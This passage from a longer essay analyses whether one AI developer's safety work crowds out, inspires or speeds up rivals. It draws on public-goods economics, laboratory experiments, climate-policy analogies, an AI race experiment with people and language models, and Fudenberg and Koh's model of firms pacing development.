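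OpenAI's agreement with California also limits how its directors may argue about this. On safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. A director could not oppose extra safety work just because it would reduce profits, but could still argue that the mission depends on the company staying ahead. The director would then need some evidence that it does.

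## Whether one developer's safety work reduces its rivals'

If developer A does extra safety work, developer B may do less of its own. L. Jonathan Cohen raised the same possibility as an objection to Singer's principle. If everyone knows that people must make up for whatever others fail to do, someone who was about to contribute can keep his money and expect the same outcome. He can infer, as Cohen puts it in a passage Finley quotes, that "those with tenderer consciences than himself would make good the deficiency". According to Pomona College's course notes on Cohen, *Shared Responsibility* (2021), a very demanding principle thus ends up encouraging people to do nothing.

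Cohen thought people should sometimes do somewhat more than their fair share, as long as they made no open-ended commitment. That limit weakens the temptation to shirk, because a shirker cannot count on others to make up the whole loss.

Michael Ridge, as Finley notes, disputes Cohen's claim about incentives in a chapter of Feltham and Cottingham's *Partiality and Impartiality* (2010). A rule that Ridge proposed in an earlier talk would also weaken the temptation to refuse one's share, although it concerns fairness and not incentives. Carrie (2005), in *Demands of Fairness*, illustrates the rule with three friends who jointly promise to pay someone £9. If one refuses to pay his £3, the other two and the person they owe should each bear £1 of the loss, so the two friends pay £4 each and the person receives £8. A friend tempted to refuse can then no longer tell himself that the person will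 still be paid in full.

Cohen's argument applies only to people who would contribute if nobody else were going to but would rather leave it to someone else. Economists have a model of such people.

### The neutrality result

In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), each person divides a fixed income between private spending and gifts to a public good. People care about the total amount of the good, not who paid for it, and each chooses the gift that suits them best given what the others give. A Nash equilibrium is a set of gifts where nobody would gain by changing only their own gift. Under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one.

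Suppose two developers, X and Y, have 100 units of money each, and each has the payoff

(100 − own gift)^0.8 × (total gifts)^0.2.

With these exponents, each developer wants to put a fifth of its resources into safety work. Its resources include the rival's gift, because safety work that Y pays for helps X as much as if X had bought it. If Y gives *r*, X wants a total of 0.2 × (100 + *r*). Y has already supplied *r* of that, so X's best gift is

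0.2 × (100 + *r*) − *r* = 20 − 0.8*r*.

Y's best gift follows the same formula. If neither commits in advance, each gives 11.1 and the total is 22.2. The other rows of the table show what happens if X commits to a gift and Y then chooses its best reply.

| X gives | Y gives | Total | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 72.5 | 60.6 |
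| 20 | 4 | 24 | 62.9 | 72.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 60.2 | 75.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 55.3 | 83.3 |

When X raises its gift from 11.1 to 20, Y withdraws 7.1 units and the total rises by only 1.8. Crowding out, the fall in one party's contribution caused by a rise in another's, is therefore 80%. If both had given 20, the total would have been 40 and each would have had a payoff of 69.6, more than either gets at the equilibrium. Crowding out increases with more contributors. Two rivals like Y would offset about 89% of X's extra gift.

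The neutrality result concerns transfers of money between people who give. Suppose a government takes 5 units from Y and gives them to X. X now gives 16.1 and Y gives 6.1, so the total is still 22.2 and each still keeps 88.9. Taxing both developers 5 units and spending the money on safety work also leaves those amounts unchanged, because each cuts its own gift by 5.

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, set out a proof for several private goods and stress two conditions for a transfer to leave total giving unchanged. The transfer must take place among people who already give, and none may stop giving because of it. If the government moves 20 units from Y to X, Y stops giving and X gives 24, so the total goes up. A regulator that taxed one contributing developer to subsidise another might therefore have no effect on total safety work unless the subsidy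 was large enough to make the taxed developer stop contributing.

### Rivals that already give nothing

Once X gives 25 or more, Y gives nothing, so each further unit from X adds a full unit to the total. Likewise, a rival that already supplies no safety goods cannot supply fewer in response to another developer's work.

In the 90-unit example, if A goes from 30 units to 60, crowding out can eliminate at most B's 10 units. The total rises from 40 to at least 60, and A pays up to $1.5 million for each unit gained, rather than the $1 million it expected. Crowding out threatens only the work of the developer that does part of its share, since the one that does nothing has no work to cut. If B withdraws, it saves $10 million at the expense of A and the public.

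C could still respond in other ways. It might replace safety work on its own products with A's published methods, just as the firms in Tsoy's model collected less data when their provider collected more. It might use what it saves to build models faster. Or, if it had been about to start contributing, perhaps after an accident, it might change its mind when it sees that A is already doing the work. The table can't show this last possibility because each developer's preferences are fixed in it.

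Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, argues that a duty to take up slack makes the situation a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, though a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because only the other can now prevent the crash. In the table, X does better by committing to give nothing, which leads Y to give 20, than by giving 11.1. If both commit to give nothing, there is no safety work and both payoffs are zero. A developer could make such a commitment by disbanding its safety research team, or by promising its computing power to customers for years ahead.

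Chahboun concludes that the duty is workable in fewer conditions than its defenders assume, because it encourages people to commit hastily and on poor information. Chahboun also concludes that it may not be an enforceable duty of justice, because it threatens the reciprocity on which such duties depend. The first conclusion is a serious worry for developers, since A can make up only part of the loss. If B and C both commit to nothing and A stops at its limit of 60, 30 units remain undone. The second conclusion is less convincing if Karnein is right to separate what A owes the public from its dealings with B.

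According to Stemplowska's *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* (2019), Owen appeals to perverse incentives to support enforcing the duty. Enforcement could remove the reward for committing first if it reached the shirkers. A company gains little by disbanding its safety team if a government will charge it for its share of the work anyway.

### Matching a rival's gifts

A developer can also subsidise or match its rivals' safety work. Faias and colleagues describe Varian's result that two contributors can both gain if each subsidises the other's gifts. They also report Liu's finding that small matching grants always make everyone better off if everyone already contributes.

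Suppose that X, instead of giving 20 units outright, promises one unit for each unit that Y gives. Y's best gift is now 20, so X still spends 20 units, but the total safety work is 40 units instead of 24. Y can no longer let X's money replace its own, because X gives only if Y does.

Matching works on B, which cares enough about safety to do some of it. It has no effect on a developer like C, which would give nothing on any terms, and in that case a developer that gave only matching money would leave the people at risk without help. Schwenkenbecher's objection to states that hold back until others act applies here too. But X can combine matching with outright gifts. If X gives 10 units outright and also matches Y's gifts, Y gives 16 and X gives 26, for a total of 42. If X gave all 26 outright, Y would give nothing and the total would be 26.

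### Andreoni's experiment

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. The study put 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and decided how many to put into a common investment, with a printed table showing the payoff for every combination.

The only equilibrium for players who cared only about their own money was to invest three tokens each, which paid everyone 61 cents. If all three invested six, each would earn 109 cents. But a player whose two partners invested six each could earn 210 cents by investing nothing.

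Some groups played this game unchanged. In others, Andreoni imitated a tax by making each player's first two tokens compulsory. Self-interested players should then have added one token to reach three again, which would be complete crowding out. If players had ignored the tax, they would have invested two tokens more than the untaxed groups. Over 20 rounds, untaxed players invested 2.78 tokens on average and taxed players 3.35. The tax raised investment by 0.57 tokens out of a possible 2, so 71.5% of the tax was crowded out.

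Players changed partners every four rounds. In the last round with each set of partners, when they had no more reason to build goodwill, crowding out rose to 84%. This is much closer to what the theory predicts than to people giving as much as before.

Taxed players could not invest fewer than two tokens, whereas about 16% of the untaxed players' choices were zero or one, so this minimum could explain part of the gap between the groups. It cannot explain all of it, because taxed players also chose four or more tokens more often (39% of cases against 26%). Two further versions of the game, designed to check whether the layout of the payoff table had affected the players, gave averages of 3.35 and 3.50.

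Andreoni suggests that many people enjoy giving but dislike being exploited. The tax made generosity less risky by guaranteeing that every partner would put in at least two tokens. If this explanation is right, the experiment is more like a common rule than like A's decision to do extra work. A minimum that binds B and C protects A from exploitation, but A's extra work doesn't protect anyone who follows its example.

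The studies Andreoni cites from outside the laboratory found much less crowding out. Government grants reduced private donations by 5% to 28% of the amount granted, with an estimate of about 13% for public radio. Andreoni points out that the experiment deliberately removed sympathy, peer pressure and commitment to a cause, all of which might keep donors giving.

Companies may have comparable reasons. If B's safety research helps it recruit staff or impress regulators, A's research cannot provide those benefits, and B would keep some of its 10 units to get them. But managers who answer to investors may also be quicker than charity donors to cut an expense that someone else will cover. The laboratory and field figures give a range to bear in mind, but they are not an estimate for developers.

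### Unilateral cuts in emissions

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, applied similar reasoning to states. He considered a country that cuts its emissions by more than its economic interest requires, perhaps because its citizens care about the environment, while all the others act in their own interest. As the first country prevents more damage, each further cut is worth less to the others, so they cut less than they otherwise would have.

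Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give a numerical example of the model with five countries. When the first raises its cuts from 30 units to 40, each of the others reduces its cuts from 47 to 46. The total rises from 218 to 224, so the other countries' reductions offset four of the ten extra units. This rate of loss is half that in the example of X and Y, which shows how much it depends on the assumed costs and benefits.

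In an experiment, 120 economics students then played the part of the countries. When all five players in a group decided at once, the results moved in the directions Hoel predicted, though not always by a statistically significant amount. In other groups, one player moved first, to test whether anyone would follow a good example.

Hoel's more worrying result applies if the countries negotiate afterwards. According to Sturm and Weimann, the early cut weakens the leading country's bargaining position, and the talks produce a smaller total reduction than they would have otherwise. Brandt (2003) summarises both findings in *Unilateral actions*, writing that total emissions at best fall by less than the unilateral cut and at worst rise. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to press their government to act alone.

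The example of X and Y shows how committing early weakens a developer's bargaining position. Before X commits itself, both would gain from a deal in which each gives 20, because each would get a payoff of 69.6 instead of 67.4. If X announces that it will give 20 with or without a deal, Y can refuse to sign, give 4 and get 72.8, so it has no reason to accept an equal deal. If the two still aimed for a total of 40, Y would agree to give at most 15.5 and X would have to give at least 24.5. In this example X's early commitment changes only how the work is divided, but in Hoel's model it can also reduce the amount of work done.

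A developer that hopes to negotiate an industry agreement does face this danger. If A has already covered B's 20 missing units without conditions, B loses little if the talks fail. A could reduce the danger by announcing its extra work for one year at a time, or by presenting part of it as a matching offer. The danger also depends on how likely a negotiation is. If B and C would never negotiate, A has no bargaining position to protect, and the people at risk lose the benefit of any work it holds back.

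Economists have also found conditions in which one country's emission cuts lead others to cut more. Copeland and Taylor (2004), in *Free trade and global warming*, show that under free trade, cuts by a group of rich countries can give poorer countries a self-interested reason to cut too. In Brandt's model, a country privately learns that cutting emissions is cheap. Because costs are similar everywhere, other countries can infer from its decision to cut that cutting would be cheap for them too.

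Brandt's mechanism seems more relevant to safety work. If rivals believe that a certain test would delay every release by months, A can prove them wrong by running it and releasing on time. That works only if the test really causes little delay. Brandt also warns that the country most likely to act alone is the one that expects the most from the others in response, so it will tend to be disappointed.

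### Sums, best shots and weakest links

In all these models the contributions add up, so a unit from one party can replace a unit from another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods whose level depends on the sum of contributions from those whose level depends on the largest one ("best shot") or the smallest one ("weakest link"). Hal Varian later applied the same distinction to the reliability of computer systems. Flood defences around a low island are a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall, however high the rest is.

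The table keeps the payoffs of X and Y but changes how their gifts combine.

| How gifts combine | X commits to 20 | X commits to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Y gives 4, level 24 | Y gives 0, level 40 |
| Best shot | Y gives 0, level 20 | Y gives 0, level 40 |
| Weakest link | Y gives 20, level 20 | Y gives 20, level 20 |

With a best-shot good, Y contributes nothing, but this does not lower the level of safety because its contribution would have been smaller than X's. With a weakest-link good, Y has reason to match X up to 20 units, because each unit it contributes raises the level for both. X's second 20 units add nothing, because Y will not go above 20. If Y did not care about safety at all, the level of a weakest-link good would be zero whatever X did.

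A published safety method is close to a best-shot good, because a worse method from a rival adds little to it. If B abandons a similar project, A may turn out to have lost nothing important, but nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. If A and B each have an independent, even chance of solving a problem, B's withdrawal lowers the chance of a solution from 75% to 50%, even though only one solution is needed. Shared tests are similar, since several developers can run one good test, although separate teams may find different faults.

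Grants from different developers roughly add together. A research group can use A's money and B's money for the same things, so B can easily give less when A gives, especially if both support the same group. The same is true of fees that keep an external evaluator in business. To keep its money from replacing a rival's, A could fund work that no rival funds or offer to match what a rival gives.

Lobbying for a common rule can achieve nothing, because a bill either passes or fails. A's extra effort helps only if it changes that outcome or improves the bill's text. B can also leave the campaign to A at little risk if it expects A to win.

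For the people a stolen dangerous model could harm, developers' security is a weakest-link good, because a thief needs only one such model and will go to the developer with the poorest defences. A safety-focused developer can publish free security software and advice, but only a rival's own staff can put them into practice on its servers. Testing a rival's unreleased models also requires its cooperation.

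Better security at A does not protect C's models, so A's spending on security does not crowd out C's and cannot replace it. Once A's defences are good enough that a thief would go elsewhere, spending more on them does little to protect the public from the theft of C's model. A would do better to make C's precautions cheaper or to support a rule that requires them.

Most safety work mixes these types. Finding a method is a best-shot problem, because only one developer has to succeed, but the method protects every user only if each developer adopts it.

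### Evidence from AI companies

Andreoni's players were students, the field estimates concern charities, and Hoel's model is about states. This evidence doesn't make up for the lack of direct studies, which the first *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged. To measure crowding out among developers, a researcher would need each company's annual spending on safety work that others can use, counted the same way at every company. Totals for "safety" would not be enough, because they could include customer support, content filters and other work that protects only the company's own products.

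The researcher would also need a case in which one developer changed its spending for reasons unrelated to its rivals. After a serious accident, all of them might spend more at once, which could look as if they were following one another even if each was only reacting to the accident. A developer short of money might also cut its grants in the same year that a rival raised its own, and the cut could look like a response to the rival.

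Counts of published papers are easier to obtain but can mislead. If B publishes less after A publishes more, B may have stopped the research or continued it without publishing. The public sees fewer findings from B either way, but B's users lose protection only if the research stops.

After Amodei made a pledge on outside evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is some evidence against crowding out, since a rival responded by promising to do more. But it is only one announcement, and a promise to pay for evaluators does not show what either company would have spent without the other.

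## Whether a developer that goes first is followed

Altman's promise to match Amodei suggests that one developer can lead a rival to do more by moving first. One possible reason is that many people will contribute if others do, which economists call conditional cooperation, and a visible first contribution gives them something to match. If developer A spends heavily on guarding against a danger, developer B may also take that as evidence that A knows something about it. Going first can also reduce the work for others, since B can copy a test that A took a year to get right.

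Conditional cooperation works only on rivals that care about fairness or want to look fair. Evidence and lower costs can influence even a company that cares only about profit, so they answer the free-riding argument more directly.

### Proving that the danger is real

Brandt and Nannerup (2013), in *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs*, imagine a country that knows how badly pollution will hurt it, while other governments can only guess. Countries set their emissions and then negotiate a treaty. If one country seems to face high damage, the treaty requires larger cuts from everyone, so a country may gain from seeming worried. Any government can claim to be worried, but a country that really expects high damage can convince the others by cutting its emissions further than a less threatened country would find worthwhile. Total emissions then fall. In Hoel's model, by contrast,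 other countries respond to an early cut by cutting less themselves.

Suppose persuading B and C to do more safety work is worth $50 million to A if A has evidence of a serious danger, and $15 million if it has none. A speech costs almost nothing, so A would give it in either case and B learns nothing from it. But A would spend $20 million on extra safety work only if it had the evidence, so B can infer from the spending that A has it. A has no reason to spend much more than $15 million on the signal, because any amount above that would already be too much to spend without evidence. Brandt and Nannerup likewise conclude that a worried country will do only as much as it needs to distinguish itself from an unworried one.

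The result depends on the treaty. Brandt and Nannerup assume that all countries comply with it and that its targets depend on how worried each country seems. They also set aside the case in which a country prefers to look unconcerned because looking worried would raise its own target too much. Without a similar negotiation among developers, A's spending can influence B only if B learns something from it about a danger that B also faces. B learns nothing about the danger if A spends more only because it is more cautious. B may also suspect that A is spending to attract customers. If A wins $20 million of business by looking careful, its safety work has cost it nothing, and B can't infer from it that the danger is real.

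### Making the work cheaper

*Leadership and Climate Policy* (Mideksa, 2021) combines signalling, lower costs and crowding out in one model. The leading country knows whether emission cuts are expensive, and it can show that they are cheap by making large ones. If the follower then cuts one tonne less for every extra tonne the leader cuts, total cuts are no larger than they would have been without a leader.

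If the leader's cuts also make the follower's cheaper, total cuts rise even where crowding out would otherwise have cancelled the effect of the signal. In one outcome of the model, the follower alone cuts more than both countries together would have cut without a leader. Mideksa's example is solar power, whose cost fell after the European Union introduced its climate policy. That policy helped Chinese manufacturers acquire the technology and skills to make solar panels.

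A weak example may do harm. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a group of richer countries committed to cutting their emissions by about 5%. Mideksa argues that other countries could take such a small commitment as a sign that cuts were expensive or hardly worth making. A developer that calls a danger grave and then spends only a token sum on reducing it could likewise lead its rivals to think that safety work is expensive or hardly worth doing.

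Openness also has a drawback in the model. If the follower can inspect the leader's technology, the leader no longer needs to make extra cuts to prove that cutting is cheap, and those cuts were useful in themselves. Mideksa finds that openness makes the world worse off unless it saves the follower enough money. A published safety method probably meets this condition, because it could save a rival most of the cost of the research, but a vague report that testing went well probably does not.

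### Good examples in the laboratory

Economists have also tested whether people follow an example when there is no treaty and nobody has secret information. In *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) studied nine groups of five students at NHH, a Norwegian business school. In each round, a student divided 20 tokens between a harmless project and one that paid its investor more but, like pollution, cost every member of the group something. Each student earned 4 if everyone chose the harmful project and 8 if everyone avoided it. One randomly chosen student in each group went first, and the other four saw that choice before making their own.

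Moving a token out of the harmful project cost the leader 0.2, and the leader gained 0.1 for each token a follower moved. Leading was therefore profitable only if each of the four followers moved at least half a token in response. Leaders had a statistically significant effect on followers, but according to Sturm and Weimann it was too weak to make leading profitable. In their later study, *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, the leaders worked for the experimenters and had instructions to set a very good example. Followers put 15% less into the harmful project than they did in rounds without a leader.

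Followers may also respond more to an example that is costly to set. In *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment*, Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2011) had nineteen groups play ten rounds in which leaders faced the same costs as everyone else and ten in which setting a good example cost leaders nothing. In the first ten rounds, leaders put 14.8 tokens into the harmful project when restraint was costly and 10.6 when it was free. Their followers put in 15.5 and 15.2, respectively. Followers showed almost no extra restraint when leaders set a much better example for free, which fits the researchers' conclusion that a given example has more effect when it is costly. They also found signs that the effect has a ceiling and weakens over time.

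If rivals react in the same way, they will imitate A less when it releases a test it had to build anyway than when it gives up something valuable. But the students knew exactly what the leader gave up, while B would have to guess.

In Sturm and Weimann's test of Hoel's model, a leader could do more or less than self-interest required. Theory predicted that a selfish country moving first would cut less and leave part of the work to the others, as developer X did best in the earlier example by committing to nothing. In practice the leaders cut more. The table gives averages per round for the version in which the leading country had no special concern for the environment. Each column covers six groups, and profits are in laboratory dollars.

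| | All decide at once | One country goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country's cut | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Each other country's cut | 51.7 | 61.0 |
| Total cut | 247.1 | 297.4 |
| Leading country's profit | 13,116 | 12,355 |
| Each other country's profit | 43,557 | 47,185 |

The total cut was 20% higher with a leader, and 12% higher in a second version where the leading country did care more about the environment. The followers earned more and the leader slightly less. With so few groups, neither the differences in cuts nor the leader's loss was statistically significant.

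Results varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Across both versions, ten of the twelve leaders set an example at or near the level that was best for the group. In three groups, everyone kept to that level until the second-to-last round. In seven, most followers took advantage of the leader and the few others who cooperated. Followers cut more in groups whose leaders cut more, but this doesn't prove that better examples attract more followers, since some leaders may have given up when nobody followed.

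Sturm and Weimann advise countries that hope to profit from leading not to expect much from setting a good example. A careful developer might instead lead to protect the people at risk, to whom the total matters more than the leader's profit. Here the total was, if anything, higher.

### An AI race with people

These games have no prize for finishing first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online to play rival companies in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

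The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. For a player who always made the unsafe choice, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Because of the prize, a player loses out by being the only careful one. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe in a single round, she takes a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, so she can expect about 99 points. Her careful opponent gets 8.6.

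Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option, and a test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The results they emphasise come from exploratory analysis, in which they looked for patterns after these predictions had failed.

The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the opponent had just played unsafe rather than safe. A safe move therefore makes the opponent's next move more likely to be safe.

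The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result only just reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis included each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that all these patterns are associations, so one player's move may not have caused the other's.

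Developer A's restraint may make a rival's restraint more likely, but A falls half a step behind in every round in which the rival does not follow.

### The same race with language models

A team that includes both researchers repeated the race with seven language models as players (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. A single model's choices also tended to be much more alike than those of different people.

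The models also differed in how much they responded to opponents. In statistical models that predicted each player's next choice, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. The 43% figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because that model chose unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Since it played against a copy of itself, its opponent's move mostly indicated how risky the game was.

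A model can also play the game without understanding it. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Retelling the same race as a different story changed Qwen's choices when the letter P stood for "safe" but not when Q did. The researchers limit their findings to the models and prompts they tested. The results are not evidence that companies will choose as these models did.

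### From games to companies

The experiments with people are more relevant, but they too show only what can happen under certain incentives, not how strongly a real developer would respond. The students could see every choice their partners made, whereas B sees only what A decides to publish. The only danger in the experimental AI race fell on the winner, so it left out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for supplying safety goods. Real companies also answer to investors, regulators and their own staff, any of whom might push them to copy a rival or stop them from doing so.

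Developers' actual decisions are therefore important evidence, though harder to interpret. The clearest case of apparent copying is the published safety framework, in which a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

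Anthropic published its safety framework before Meta and xAI published theirs, which fits imitation, but governments were also pressing developers to publish. Before the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI both published theirs that month. Anthropic's had been public for 17 months by then, so the deadline explains the timing better than Anthropic's example does. California's Senate Bill 53 later required large developers to publish such frameworks.

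Even so, Anthropic's early move may have mattered. Governments could ask for a framework more easily once a company had written one, and companies that might have called the request impractical could see a working example. This resembles Brandt's earlier model, in which other countries see one country cut emissions and learn that doing so is cheap. If Anthropic's move did matter, it influenced rivals partly through governments, and A could have the same effect even if no competitor admired what it did.

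A framework is also easier to copy than the work it describes. B can publish a framework in a few weeks and still run half as many tests as A. To tell whether B has followed A's example, an outsider would need to know how much testing each does, not just whether both have a framework.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities, risks and test results, spread with less help from the law. In 2018 a group made up mostly of Google researchers proposed the "model card", a short standard description of a model. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic now publishes system cards too. The practice may have spread partly because developers can reuse the format of an earlier report, which makes a new one easier to write. Customers and journalists had also come to expect such reports, so leaving one out could embarrass a company. A purely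 self-interested developer could copy the practice for either reason.

Cross-testing spread in a different way. In 2025, before their talks on a binding agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. Each company received something in return for its work, as in the matching offer that X made to Y, so neither had to go first and hope that the other would follow. This makes cross-testing safer for the companies that take part, but it doesn't bring in a developer that refuses to exchange.

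Altman's promise to match Amodei on outside evaluators is the best candidate for direct imitation, because he was answering a specific pledge by a rival. He may also have wanted to avoid looking less careful than Anthropic. If so, he was still responding to Anthropic's example, but the effect would probably last only while the public was paying attention. A developer can test this by continuing the practice after the attention fades and seeing whether its rival does too.

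A developer that goes first therefore cannot predict the total effect of its work with much confidence. In the 90-unit example, A's extra 30 units bring the total to only 60 if B withdraws its work, but to 75 if B follows and adds 5. On the slack-taking view, A owes the extra work either way, but it should choose work that is useful even if nobody follows, and prefer the kinds that B can see, check and easily adopt.

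## Whether shared safety work speeds up the race

Even if rivals keep up their own safety spending, they can respond to free safety work by building models faster. Suppose developer A publishes a method that halves the danger of training a new model. Developer B would now face half the risk at its old speed, so it might start a larger training run sooner than it would have dared before. The public would then get less protection from the method than if B had kept its old speed.

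A's method could also speed B up by making B's models better or cheaper. This would happen even if B ignored risk, because B could build a better product with the same computing power.

### A safety method that made a better product

The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop RLHF to make models do what people intend. Customers want that too, and OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method from 2017 to 2020 against the charge that the research did more harm than good.

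One commenter under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* argues that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimates that this added about $10 billion of investment in AI and credits RLHF with at least half of it. Christiano replies that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that other researchers would have built something similar. He thinks ChatGPT had such an impact because people had not realised how capable language models already were, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

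Christiano guesses that the release of ChatGPT brought artificial general intelligence one to four weeks closer. A commenter guesses 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expect more of the new money to go directly into building such a system. If half of that effect came from RLHF, then RLHF accounts for 4 to 8 weeks. Neither guess is based on a measurement or includes RLHF's effect on safety.

A method like this has a low or negative safety tax, which is the extra cost of deploying a system that follows human values instead of an equally capable one that does not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that the tax can be negative when only safe products sell, as may be true of self-driving cars. A low tax helps A, because even developer C, which does no safety work for others, will adopt a method that improves its product. But the improvement also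 helps C compete.

Free tools and grants of computing power can have a similar effect by saving a rival money. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and a number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, a developer that doubles both amounts becomes safer only when θ is below 1. A developer with an 80% chance of causing no disaster would rise to 83% if θ were 0.5, but fall to 77% if θ were 1.5. So if A saves a rival money, the rival could become more dangerous even if it divides its budget as before.

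### Fudenberg and Koh's game

RLHF sped up development by improving a product. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study how safety progress affects the pace when it changes the danger but not the product. In their model, two firms can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a fixed maximum. A firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the safety threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster, which continues even if they pause, because the dangerous models already exist.

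In symbols, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the firms' capabilities, and each rises at a speed between 0 and 1. The rest of the model is:

- The safety threshold is *S* = *S*₀ + *gt*, where *t* is time and *g*, the speed of safety progress, lies between 0 and 1.
- The gap is *D*, the higher of *K*₁ and *K*₂ minus *S*.
- The hazard, or rate of disaster per unit of time, is zero when *D* is zero or less. Above that it is λ₀ + φ(*D*), where λ₀ is a jump at the threshold and φ(*D*) never falls as the gap grows.
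- Until a disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(α*K*₁ − β*K*₂), with α greater than β, and firm 2's profit follows the same rule.

In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace themselves to match the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the firms avoid the hazard. Pacing together is therefore better for both when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm whose rival races regardless gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. It will slow down alone only if λ is greater than that.

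Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs divide the outcomes when firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the race:

| Hazard λ | Equilibria from a tie at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; racing throughout is not an equilibrium |

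When the hazard varies with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the varying hazard.

Safety work can push a pair of firms toward either pacing or racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are possible at a hazard of 0.6. If safety research speeds up until *g* is 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, both below the hazard, and the firms no longer have a racing equilibrium. They now give up little growth by keeping to the threshold. But if the research leaves *g* at 0.5 and instead makes any model above the threshold less dangerous, cutting the hazard to 0.4, the hazard falls below the lower cutoff and the firms can no longer sustain pacing.

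Whether the lower hazard protects the public depends on whether the firms were already racing. If they were, the chance of a disaster in the first unit of time falls from 45% to 33%. If they were pacing and the lower hazard leads them to race, it rises from zero to 33%. The cutoffs depend on the ratio λ/(1 − *g*), so work that cuts the hazard by a third leaves the incentives unchanged only if it also cuts 1 − *g* by a third.

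A single published method may be closer to a one-off rise in the threshold than to a permanent change in *g* or λ. If the firms are pacing, they race until they reach the new threshold. With *g* at 0.5, a rise of 0.2 lets them race at full speed for 0.4 units of time. Observers would see A's work speed up the race, but this adds no danger in the model. If the firms are already far above the threshold, the same rise may bring safety close enough for the leader to prefer waiting to racing on.

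Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress until they deploy a model. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then build a lead before its rival responds. With the values above and a hazard of 0.8, pacing survives if the rival finds out within about 0.35 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. Safety work that lowers the hazard could therefore make a pacing agreement more vulnerable to secrecy. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay before a rival finds out.

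Because *g* is set outside the game and neither firm pays for it, the model cannot show whether one firm's safety research would reduce the other's. The firms in the model also care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

### Gan's race among three developers

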